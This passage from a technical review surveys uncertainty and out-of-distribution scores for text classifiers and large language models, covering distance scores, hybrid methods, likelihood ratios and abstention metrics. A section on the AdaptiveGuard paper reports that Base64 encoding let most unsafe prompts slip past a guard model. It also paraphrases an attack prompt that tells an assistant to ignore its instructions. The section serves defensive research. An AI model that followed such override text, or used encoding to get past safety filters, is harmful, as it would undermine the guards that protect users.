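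The area can make a difference look larger than it would be in practice. In another test, Vazhentsev and colleagues passed the least certain paraphrase decisions to a person who always answers correctly. The model alone was 88.4% accurate. When the person took 20% of the pairs, the combined accuracy was 95.2% with the best version of distance and 94.7% with softmax confidence. At 40%, it was 98.5% and 96.8%. Out of 1,000 pairs, distance therefore leaves 48 errors instead of 53 when the person takes 20%, and 15 instead of 32 when the person takes 40%, so it was most useful to a team that could check many answers by hand.

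Distance probably had an advantage here partly because the models were classifiers with distinct classes, so an uncertain sentence could fall in the gap between clusters. The training sets may also have helped, since Vazhentsev and colleagues cut SST-2 to a tenth of its size to simulate a shortage of data. With less data, more test inputs fall in regions with few training examples, where distance is informative.

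### Subjective labels

Distance did less well on tasks where people disagree about the right label. In 2023, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, tested it on five datasets for detecting toxic comments and three other datasets with fuzzy labels. Their results for ELECTRA, again as areas where lower is better, included these:

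| Score | ParaDetox | ToxiGen | Jigsaw | Twitter | 20 Newsgroups | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 27.2 | 71.0 | 112 | 887 | 433 | 3,529 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.8 | 66.2 | 101 | 913 | 436 | 4,693 |
| Hybrid of the two | 11.3 | 63.7 | 95 | 878 | 383 | 3,551 |

The first five columns are toxicity and topic tasks, and the last is product reviews. On ParaDetox, the area for confidence was more than twice the area for distance, while on Amazon reviews the area for distance was a third larger. Distance also did worse than confidence on Twitter, where the researchers had built the test set from tweets on which annotators strongly disagreed. This fits the idea that distance misses errors caused by ambiguity.

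### A different score for each region

The third row of the table comes from the paper's method, Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification (HUQ), which treats an input differently depending on where it lies. It needs a distance $E(x)$, such as Mahalanobis distance, and a measure of doubt $A(x)$, such as one minus the softmax confidence. The two have different scales, so HUQ replaces each with its rank in a stored set $D$ of examples. It then proceeds as follows:

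1. If the distance is below a threshold $\delta_{\min}$, the input counts as familiar.
2. If a familiar input's doubt is above a second threshold $\delta_{\max}$, the input counts as ambiguous, and its score is its doubt rank among all the stored examples.
3. For any other familiar input, the score is its doubt rank among only the stored examples that are familiar. There are fewer of these, so the score is low.
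4. For an input that isn't familiar, the score is a weighted average of the two ranks.

With $R(\cdot, D)$ for the rank within $D$, and $D_{\text{fam}}$ for the familiar examples in $D$,

$$U(x) = \begin{cases} R(A(x), D_{\text{fam}}) & \text{familiar and clear} \\ R(A(x), D) & \text{familiar and ambiguous} \\ (1-\alpha)\,R(E(x), D) + \alpha\,R(A(x), D) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This invented case has 1,000 stored examples, and the 200 with the smallest distances count as familiar. Familiar inputs with a doubt rank above 950 count as ambiguous, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

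| Comment | Distance rank | Doubt rank | Plain average of ranks | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | 150 | 500 | 325 | 100 |
| Sarcastic joke | 100 | 980 | 540 | 980 |
| Unfamiliar slang | 990 | 300 | 645 | 645 |

The insult's HUQ score of 100 is its doubt rank among the 200 familiar examples. HUQ refuses the joke before the slang. A plain average of ranks, equivalent to the percentile-rank sum of Ren and colleagues, would refuse the slang first, because the joke's small distance partly offsets its doubt rank.

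Mukhoti and colleagues recommend using density alone for inputs that look unfamiliar. HUQ also gives some weight to the classifier's uncertainty on these inputs, because a classifier can often generalise to them, and its probabilities are then still somewhat informative.

### Tuning the hybrid and what it gains

HUQ has three settings, the thresholds $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ and the weight $\alpha$. Vazhentsev and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training set, tried 165 combinations on it (11 values of $\alpha$, five of $\delta_{\min}$ and three of $\delta_{\max}$), and kept the one with the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve. This tuning requires no unfamiliar examples. The thresholds are quantiles of the training scores. The paper prints them with percent signs, such as 0.2% or 0.9%, but they seem to be fractions, which would mean that at most 20% of the training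 examples count as familiar.

HUQ beat both of the scores it combines on six of the eight datasets with each of the two models tested, ELECTRA and BERT. But its gain over the better of the two scores was usually small compared with the variation between runs. On Jigsaw, for example, HUQ's area was 95 with a standard deviation of 11, against 101 with a standard deviation of 19 for distance alone. The largest gain, on 20 Newsgroups, was about 12%.

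HUQ's main advantage is that a team doesn't have to know in advance whether distance or confidence suits its data better. On Amazon reviews, HUQ avoided nearly all of the performance loss from using distance alone, and on ParaDetox it avoided the much larger loss from using confidence alone. It adds less than 5% to the classifier's running time, while the ensembles in the same comparison added 400%. HUQ usually ranked first, or second behind the ensemble, and it beat the ensemble on three datasets.

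HUQ gained least where the test data differed most from the training data. The researchers measured this difference by training a simple classifier to tell training examples from test examples by their embeddings. On Amazon reviews, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.75, and a density-based version of HUQ improved on the better of the two scores it combines by only 0.3%. On ToxiGen, the classifier's F1 was 0 and the improvement was 11%.

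The paper attributes errors under a large shift mostly to unfamiliar inputs, which distance already handles well. That can't be right for Amazon reviews, where distance did much worse than confidence. The shift there may instead resemble a background shift, in which the test reviews look unusual but are no harder to classify. In that case distance adds mostly noise, and the best hybrid score would leave it out.

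HUQ's rules also make the score jump. In the case with 1,000 stored examples, a familiar comment with a doubt rank of 949 scores at most 200, while one with a rank of 951 scores 951. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) developed a smoother version, HUQ-2, for medical texts and used it to predict deaths from hospital records, assign diagnostic codes and classify outpatient visits. Other work has applied hybrid scores to the answers of large language models.

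### Training a model to predict errors

Instead of designing a formula, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a small second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the main model's answer is right. The main model was a BERT model trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out a span of a given passage. They ran it on questions it hadn't trained on and noted which answers were right. They then trained the calibrator, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), to predict this from the passage length, the answer length and the main model's five highest probabilities.

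The calibrator's training questions came half from SQuAD and half from another source, such as news or trivia. The test was an even mix of SQuAD and a third source not used to train the calibrator. The results are averages over all 20 ways to choose one source for training and a different one for testing from the five sources besides SQuAD. The table shows the share of questions each method can answer while keeping a given accuracy.

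| Method | At 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48% | 21% |
| Confidence, after also training the main model on the second source | 52% | 23% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second source | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ordering of answers | 75% | 67% |

Training the calibrator on SQuAD alone raised coverage from 48% to 54%, so most of its gain didn't require unfamiliar questions. Softmax confidence did poorly on the mixture because the model was overconfident on unfamiliar questions and answered too many of them compared with familiar ones. All the methods remained far from ordering the questions perfectly, especially at 90% accuracy.

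Kamath and colleagues rejected refusing every outlier as too conservative, because question-answering models often get a fair share of unfamiliar questions right. Refusing them all would lose those correct answers, like the 40 in the example with 1,000 requests. The calibrator they used instead didn't include an embedding distance, but a team could add one as an eighth number.

The methods differ a good deal in the data they need for tuning.

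| Method | Familiar examples for tuning | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ranks | None with labels, only stored scores | None |
| HUQ | A fifth of the training set, with labels | None |
| Calibrator | 2,000 with labels, held back from training | 2,000 with labels, from any other source |

A rank sum is the obvious choice for a team without spare labels, but it gives both scores the same weight whether or not distance is useful for the task. HUQ learns the weight, but only from familiar examples, so the weight may be wrong for unfamiliar inputs. The calibrator can also learn from unfamiliar examples. These don't have to match the inputs that arrive later, but they must differ enough from the familiar data to show where the model becomes overconfident.

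### Recent tests under a change of source

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) ran the most direct test of these scores for text classifiers since then, in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to label sentences as simple or complex for a language learner, using texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. They then ran it on other material, including Wikipedia articles, their counterparts in a children's encyclopedia, and simplified Spanish news, some of it in languages the classifier hadn't been fine-tuned on, such as Catalan. The average F1 over the two classes fell from 0.83 on the original kind of text to 0.68 on the encyclopedias and 0.67 on the Spanish news.

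On the original kind of text, Khallaf and Sharoff call Mahalanobis distance the most reliable score across all languages and measures. HUQ ranked errors well, but its scores were poor as probabilities, as expected of scores built from ranks. Softmax confidence was nearly as good as the best methods and required no extra work. Refusing the 10% of sentences with the lowest confidence raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. Each round of testing took 5.8 seconds with Mahalanobis distance, 1.6 with softmax confidence and 21 with dropout.

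On the new sources, refusing sentences helped less, and the distance-based scores became erratic, even though they are meant for unfamiliar text. In some cases, refusing the sentences with the largest distances lowered F1. Dropout remained more reliable. The distance scores probably did worse because every sentence came from a new source, so all of them were far from the reference set, and the order of their distances reflected differences in style more than the chance of an error.

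They also computed Kendall's tau between a score's AUROC for detecting errors and the F1 after the system refuses the least certain 5% of sentences. Tau ranged from 0.01 in English to 0.34 in Arabic, so the score that ranks errors best overall may not be the best when the system refuses only a few inputs. A team that can accept refusing 5% of inputs should compare scores at that rate.

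## From 2023: distance scores on the prompts of large language models

A system can score a prompt before the language model generates any output, so refusing then takes almost no compute. Unlike the summarizers and translators in the earlier tests, most large language models since 2023 are decoder-only, meaning a single stack of layers both processes the input and generates the output.

In a decoder-only model, the last token's hidden state is the only one that reflects the whole prompt, so detectors commonly use it as the embedding. Pre-training shaped that state to predict the next token, so it may not summarize the text well. Many existing detectors, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, are also designed for classifiers, but a decoder-only model has no output layer with a weight vector for each class.

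The pre-training data of a large model covers much of the web, so very few texts are unlike all of it. In most of this work, "familiar" means similar to the examples of a particular task. A recipe is unfamiliar to a tax assistant, even if the pre-training data contained many recipes. A large distance therefore suggests that the prompt doesn't belong to the task, but the model may still be able to answer it.

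### LLaMA without fine-tuning

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested the usual scores on LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. They computed class-wise Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance on the last token's hidden state. LLaMA produces words instead of class probabilities, so for softmax confidence they used the probability of the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive", and renamed any classes that began with the same token.

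In the far tests, either SST-2 film reviews or 20 Newsgroups posts were familiar, and datasets from other tasks were unfamiliar. The near tests used the banking and travel domains of CLINC150, with half of each domain's intents familiar and the other half unfamiliar. These are the AUROCs before fine-tuning.

| Familiar set | Score | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (far) | Mahalanobis distance | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
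| | Softmax confidence | 0.905 | 0.939 | 0.881 | 0.776 |
| 20 Newsgroups (far) | Mahalanobis distance | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| | Softmax confidence | 0.441 | 0.622 | 0.533 | 0.616 |
| Banking (near) | Mahalanobis distance | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.951 |
| | Cosine distance | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.956 |
| | Softmax confidence | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.823 |
| Travel (near) | Mahalanobis distance | 0.895 | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.959 |
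| | Cosine distance | 0.887 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.976 |
| | Softmax confidence | 0.584 | 0.639 | 0.650 | 0.739 |

On the far tests, cosine distance was within 0.003 of Mahalanobis distance at every size. These near-perfect results don't show much about LLaMA in particular, since pre-trained RoBERTa does almost as well on the same kind of test, where length and style are strong clues. The weak results for softmax confidence aren't surprising. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned often fails to produce a class name at all, so the probabilities of the class names mean little.

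The near tests are more informative. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar requests, Mahalanobis distance accepted 57% of the unfamiliar banking requests at 7B and 26% at 65B. For travel, the share fell from 68% to 18%. Liu and colleagues conclude that near detection improves with size, but most of the improvement comes from the 65B model. The banking results barely changed between 7B and 30B, and on travel the 30B model did worse than the 13B model by Mahalanobis distance.

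Storing the weights in fewer bits saves memory but can hurt detection. With SST-2 as the familiar set, 16-bit weights left the 7B model's Mahalanobis AUROC almost unchanged at 0.990, but 8-bit weights cut it to 0.955.

### Fine-tuning and tiny reference sets

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B model to write the class name after each text as ordinary output, which they call generative fine-tuning. To reduce computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The table shows how the AUROC changed as the number of examples per class grew. That number limited both the fine-tuning data and the reference set, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The column without fine-tuning uses the full reference set.

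| Familiar set | Score | No fine-tuning | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Mahalanobis distance | 0.997 | 0.500 | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| | Cosine distance | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Banking | Mahalanobis distance | 0.896 | 0.500 | 0.863 | 0.937 | 0.958 |
| | Cosine distance | 0.891 | 0.905 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Travel | Mahalanobis distance | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
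| | Cosine distance | 0.887 | 0.910 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.978 |

With one example per class, Mahalanobis distance is useless. Each class mean is identical to its only example, so nothing varies around the means and the covariance matrix is all zeros. Its pseudo-inverse is also zero, which gives every text a distance of 0 and would explain an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Five examples per class are still too few to cover the embedding space. With eight intents, they can show variation in at most 32 directions, and the embeddings of the 7B model have 4,096 dimensions.

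Cosine distance needs no covariance matrix, so it suits teams with only a few examples. But at the usual threshold, the one-example detector for banking accepted 51% of unfamiliar requests, and the model it screened requests for classified only 59% of familiar requests correctly.

Full fine-tuning helped a lot on the near tests. With cosine distance, the share of unfamiliar requests accepted fell from 59% to 15% on banking and from 74% to 5% on travel. Softmax confidence also improved to 0.936 on banking, which narrowed the gap between confidence and distance from 17 points to between two and three. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the same banking intents, reached only 0.821 with Mahalanobis distance. It mistook most questions about bills for questions about the bank balance, while LLaMA usually told the two apart.

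Uppaal and colleagues found that detection got worse as they fine-tuned RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues saw the same decline in LLaMA when they replaced its word-predicting layer with a classifier and trained it on SST-2. When they instead used generative fine-tuning, in which the model writes the labels as words, they report that accuracy rose without making detection by distance worse.

The experiment covered one familiar set, and it left out IMDB reviews because SST-2 and IMDB are both about sentiment. Fine-tuning had hurt RoBERTa most on that pair, because the two differ only in style. These tests therefore don't show whether generative fine-tuning also preserves the detection of a new style.

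### Do the embeddings spread evenly?

Liu and colleagues explain their results by the way embeddings fill the space. Earlier research had found that BERT-style models squeeze sentence embeddings into a narrow cone, so that any two of them point in nearly the same direction. The embeddings of large language models, they argue, spread evenly in all directions, a property called isotropy, and this lets cosine distance tell texts apart. They measure it by the average cosine between all pairs of $n$ texts:

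$$A = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\left|\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(z_i, z_j)\right|$$

On CLINC150, $A$ is 0.999 for RoBERTa-large and 0.473 for LLaMA-7B.

If the embeddings were evenly spread, though, $A$ would be near 0, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03 about 95% of the time. The average cosine between a text and the centre of the whole collection is roughly $\sqrt{A}$. For LLaMA this is 0.69, an angle of about 47°, compared with less than 2° for RoBERTa-large. LLaMA's embeddings therefore also lie in a cone, but a much wider one than RoBERTa-large's.

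*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when models should decline to answer, makes the opposite claim, that familiar inputs concentrate in a narrow cone and predictions become less reliable outside it. The supporting test, on Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, counts correctly answered questions as familiar and wrongly answered ones as unfamiliar. The correctly answered questions were closer in angle to their own group's average direction than the wrongly answered ones were. This shows that the two groups point in somewhat different directions, but it doesn't measure how narrow the cone is. A model can also get an ordinary question wrong, so a wrong answer doesn't establish that the question was unfamiliar.

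*Trust The Typical* (2026) repeats the claim of evenness and builds a safety filter on it. *EigenTrack* (2025) also supports evenness, arguing that hidden states average out to roughly zero, partly because each layer normalises them. But this normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers within each vector, which doesn't stop the vectors from sharing a direction. For example, the numbers in (1, −1) and in (3, −3) both average zero, but the cosine between the two vectors is 1.

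The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different sets of texts. The embeddings of prompts for one task can share a direction, while those of prompts for all tasks together spread much more widely. Liu and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, since the average cosine similarity is higher for banking requests alone (0.553) than for all of CLINC150 (0.473).

Evenness is a shaky explanation for the success of cosine distance. A cosine detector only needs familiar texts to lie closer to each other than to unfamiliar texts, and that can happen inside a narrow cone. Without fine-tuning, cosine distance on RoBERTa-large still reached 0.998 with 20 Newsgroups as the familiar set. Cosine distance was also not generally the better score on LLaMA. Across the 16 combinations of model size and familiar set without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC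 in ten, cosine distance had the higher AUROC in five, and the two tied in one. Cosine distance had its clear advantage when there were few examples, where the covariance matrix is a problem for Mahalanobis distance.

Angles need one more precaution. If a typical familiar prompt lies 47° from the central direction, then a prompt at 20° is also odd, although a score that rewards closeness to the centre would rate it as the most familiar of all. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) deals with this by fitting a bell curve to the angles of normal prompts. With $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ their mean and standard deviation, the score for an angle $\theta$ is

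$$s(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta(x)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

If the mean angle is 47° and the standard deviation is 3°, prompts at 38° and 56° get the same score because both are three standard deviations from the mean. The method needs no harmful examples and no guess about whether harmful prompts will fall above or below the mean.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

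A rival score uses no embeddings. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare how probable a text is under the original model and under the version fine-tuned on the task:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

Fine-tuning raises the probability of texts like the task's examples, so a familiar text gets a low ratio. The base model serves as the background, as C4 did for relative Mahalanobis distance. Many teams already have both models, and the score needs no class labels.

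The division matters because the probability of a text depends heavily on its length. In this invented example, a model has been fine-tuned on legal documents, and the figures are natural logarithms.

| Text | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause from a lease | −60 | −45 | −15 |
| Limerick | −60 | −64 | 4 |
| "Thanks a lot" | −8 | −9 | 1 |

The thank-you note looks the most familiar of the three by probability alone, but the ratio correctly picks the lease. Probability alone also failed in the experiments. With 20 Newsgroups as the familiar set and SST-2 as the unfamiliar one, the fine-tuned model's probability had an AUROC of 0.008, since newsgroup posts are far longer than the review snippets.

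Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models. The table compares AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with those for embedding distance. The distances in the first three rows come from pre-trained RoBERTa, following Uppaal and colleagues. Those in the last three come from the method of Podolskiy and colleagues, which trains on the intent labels.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | Probability alone | Likelihood ratio | Embedding distance |
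|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0.063 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| ROSTD → out-of-scope requests | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS → two hidden intents | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 → out-of-scope requests | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio is as good as distance on far inputs and on the two datasets with few intents. It is clearly worse on CLINC150, where the 13-billion-parameter model did no better (0.915). Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help most on CLINC150 because it has 150 intents. Distance is therefore probably the better choice for a team with labelled intents, while a team with only unlabelled documents may prefer the ratio.

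The ratio also relies on unfamiliar text being normal language, which spam often isn't. On a set of text messages, where spammers misspell words to get past filters, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for probability alone. On company emails the ratio did better, at 0.991 compared with 0.721.

Short questions are harder because they contain little text. Zhang and colleagues gave general questions to models specialised in maths and in law. They computed the ratio for the question, for the specialised model's answer alone, and for that answer given the question.

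| Model | Unfamiliar questions | Question | Answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | SQuAD (encyclopedia) | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Maths | BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Maths | PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law | SQuAD | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

Distance scores computed on the question alone did worse than chance in four of the six rows. Only scores computed on the answer alone stayed above 0.5 in all six. A specialised model's answer can reveal that a question is outside its field. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the maths model calculated the percentage of states that have one and gave 30 as its answer. But a score that needs the answer loses the main benefit of checking the prompt, which is that the model doesn't have to generate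 an answer first.

### Which features follow which

A company whose assistant covers one subject may want to reject prompts about other subjects without fine-tuning. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) do this in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* by recording how a prompt's representation changes from layer to layer in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

The detector first passes each hidden state through a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, about 16,000 here, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as company earnings. The detector then averages the features over the prompt's tokens, drops those common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest at each layer.

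From familiar prompts alone, it then counts how often feature $i$ at one layer goes with feature $j$ at the next, which gives a probability $p_\ell(j \mid i)$. With ten active features at each layer, a new prompt has 100 such pairs between one layer and the next. Its score at layer $\ell$ is their average surprise:

$$a_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{(i,j)} -\log p_\ell(j \mid i)$$

A pair with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with probability 0.0001 adds 9.2. The final score is the average over layers. Like the smoothness score of Jelenić and colleagues, it is computed from the steps between layers, but it compares them with a reference set.

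The AUROCs below compare this score with the likelihood ratio for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the AG News test, one of four news topics is familiar and the other three are unfamiliar, and the AUROC is the average over the four choices of familiar topic.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
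| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AG News, one topic → the rest | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD → out-of-scope requests | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS → two hidden intents | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CLINC150 → out-of-scope requests | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Transitions do clearly better on news topics but worse on IMDB and, with the smaller model, on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the CLINC150 result to intents so specific that many of them activate the same features, which keeps the detector from separating supported requests from unsupported ones. The larger model narrows the gap on CLINC150 but does worse than the smaller one on news topics, ROSTD and SNIPS, and their explanation doesn't cover those worse results.

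The detector's mistakes on news are often reasonable. When business news was the familiar topic, the science and technology articles it accepted most confidently were about things like Intel's profits. The feature labels let a developer see this, which is an advantage over a bare distance.

Checking pairs of features from neighbouring layers, rather than only which features were active, raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92, so the transitions themselves are informative. Replacing the features with the raw hidden states, cut down to their 32 strongest values, gave 0.75 on news topics. That reduction is too crude to show that raw hidden states are poor in general, and the comparison includes neither Mahalanobis nor cosine distance, so it is unclear whether the autoencoders are worth the extra work. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) uses the hidden states, layer by layer,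 and fits a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around familiar examples.

### Questions that the text can't answer

A prompt can fit the task and still have no good answer. Suppose a user pastes in a rental contract that never mentions notice and asks how much notice the tenant must give. Language models often make up a figure. The prompt's topic and style are ordinary, so a distance score is unlikely to flag it.

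Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, found that a language model's hidden states encode whether a question is answerable, even when the model invents an answer. The hidden state at the first token of the answer was often a strong indicator, so a system could stop generating almost immediately.

Their method was a trained probe, not a distance score. A probe learns from labelled answerable and unanswerable examples and finds the direction that separates them, while a distance score learns only from familiar examples and adds up deviations in every direction. In the earlier example with 1,001 directions, where the two groups differed in only one, Mahalanobis distance ranked a random pair correctly about 65% of the time. A probe that had found that direction would almost always do so.

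The probe has a narrower scope, however. It detects only the property in its training labels, and it may or may not flag a prompt that is strange in some other way. A distance score can react to unlabeled kinds of strangeness, as long as they are large. The finding that hidden states encode answerability is therefore not evidence that distance would detect it, and a team worried about missing information in documents should collect examples and train a probe.

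### Prompts far from both safe and unsafe ones

The scores described so far need the protected model's hidden states or token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for closed models. The newest model in the detection tests above is Gemma 2, from 2024, which is much weaker than the leading models of 2026. A separate guard model avoids the access problem because it reads the prompt before the main model does, so it can protect any model.

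Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built such a guard with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant runs on a language model. They were worried about jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. Existing guards learn from known unsafe prompts and can miss new forms. LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used open guard model, blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but 12 when the researchers rewrote the same prompts in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

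AdaptiveGuard is a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It also computes the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt's embedding to the nearer of the two class means. The embedding is the mean of the token vectors in the second-to-last layer.

The classifier blocks a prompt close to the unsafe mean as a known kind of attack. If a prompt is far from both means, the system treats it as new and uses it to update the guard with LoRA.

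The test set had 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances, the distance score caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks (an F1 of 96.1%). It did better than a likelihood ratio, an ensemble, and the energy score, which is based on the classifier's raw class scores. Using the detected prompts, the guard reached its best defence against each new type of attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, and its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed around 85%.

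The detection test was easier than "unseen attacks" suggests. Training included 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection, and a second loss term pushed such prompts away from ordinary ones. The ordinary training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, while several of the attacks wrap the request in code or a role-play story, so length probably made the attacks easier to detect.

Some attacks also look like ordinary prompts. One of Yang and colleagues' own examples asks the assistant, in plain English, to ignore its instructions and explain how to pass a toll point without paying. Its vocabulary is what one would expect in prompts to a toll company's assistant. *Trust The Typical*, by contrast, describes attack prompts as out-of-distribution by definition, because they must deviate from natural language. Any detector of this kind can also fail against a user or model that adapts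 to it.

False alarms matter more here than in a system that only refuses prompts, because each flag triggers an update to the guard. The test figures imply that the detector flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If 1 prompt in 100 were a jailbreak, about 78% of the flags would be false. The update experiments used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly identified, so they don't show what happens to the guard when most of the prompts it learns from are harmless.

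## From 2024: distance scores on the answers of large language models

A prompt can fit an assistant's task and still get a wrong answer. If wrong answers tend to lie further from a reference set than right ones, a system could measure each answer's distance and withhold those that are too far away. The same idea had given mixed results for summaries, where output distance was almost unrelated to quality on familiar articles.

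Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared more than two dozen uncertainty scores on the same answers, and the distance scores were among the worst. The answers came from two open models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, neither trained to follow instructions. The models answered questions about a text (CoQA), trivia questions (TriviaQA), multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU) and school maths problems (GSM8k). They also summarized BBC articles and translated French and German into English.

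The distance scores used the mean of the last layer's hidden states over the answer's tokens. For each dataset, the researchers set aside 1,000 training examples to fit the Gaussian.

### Scoring the order of rejection

The benchmark judges scores by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). PRR takes the average quality of the remaining answers as a system rejects them one at a time, which is the area under the quality-against-abstention curve, and places it between the areas for random order and for perfect order:

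$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

If two of four answers are right, a perfect score rejects the two wrong ones first. As zero to three answers are rejected, the share of right answers among those kept is 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1, which averages 0.79. Random order gives 0.5 on average. A score that rejects a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gives 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.67. Its PRR is its gain over random order divided by the perfect score's gain, 0.17/0.29, or 0.57. A score that rejects both right answers first has a PRR of −1.

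PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with a summary. AUROC requires a cut-off between right and wrong answers. Vashurin and colleagues point out that papers choose this cut-off arbitrarily, which makes their results hard to compare.

Quality here means AlignScore for CoQA and TriviaQA, and accuracy for MMLU and GSM8k. AlignScore is a separate model's score for whether one text supports another. The table gives the PRR on each dataset for Mistral and the averages for both models.

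| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8k | Average, Mistral | Average, Stable LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Perplexity | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
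| Hybrid of distance and probability | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer, so it requires no extra computation. Distance was no better than ordering the answers at random on three of the four datasets. Distance was informative on the maths problems, and with Mistral it beat perplexity, but sequence probability was still better.

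Distance contributed almost nothing to the hybrid score outside GSM8k. On the other three datasets, the hybrid's PRR was within 0.01 of perplexity's for both models, which suggests that it ranked the answers in mostly the same order as perplexity. On GSM8k, the hybrid reached 0.50 with Stable LM, the best result of any score there, compared with 0.43 for perplexity.

In translation, distance had a PRR between −0.05 and 0.06 when quality was measured with COMET, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for sequence probability. Summarization was a poor test for any score because the summaries differed little in quality. Their average AlignScore was 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, so nearly all of them were bad.

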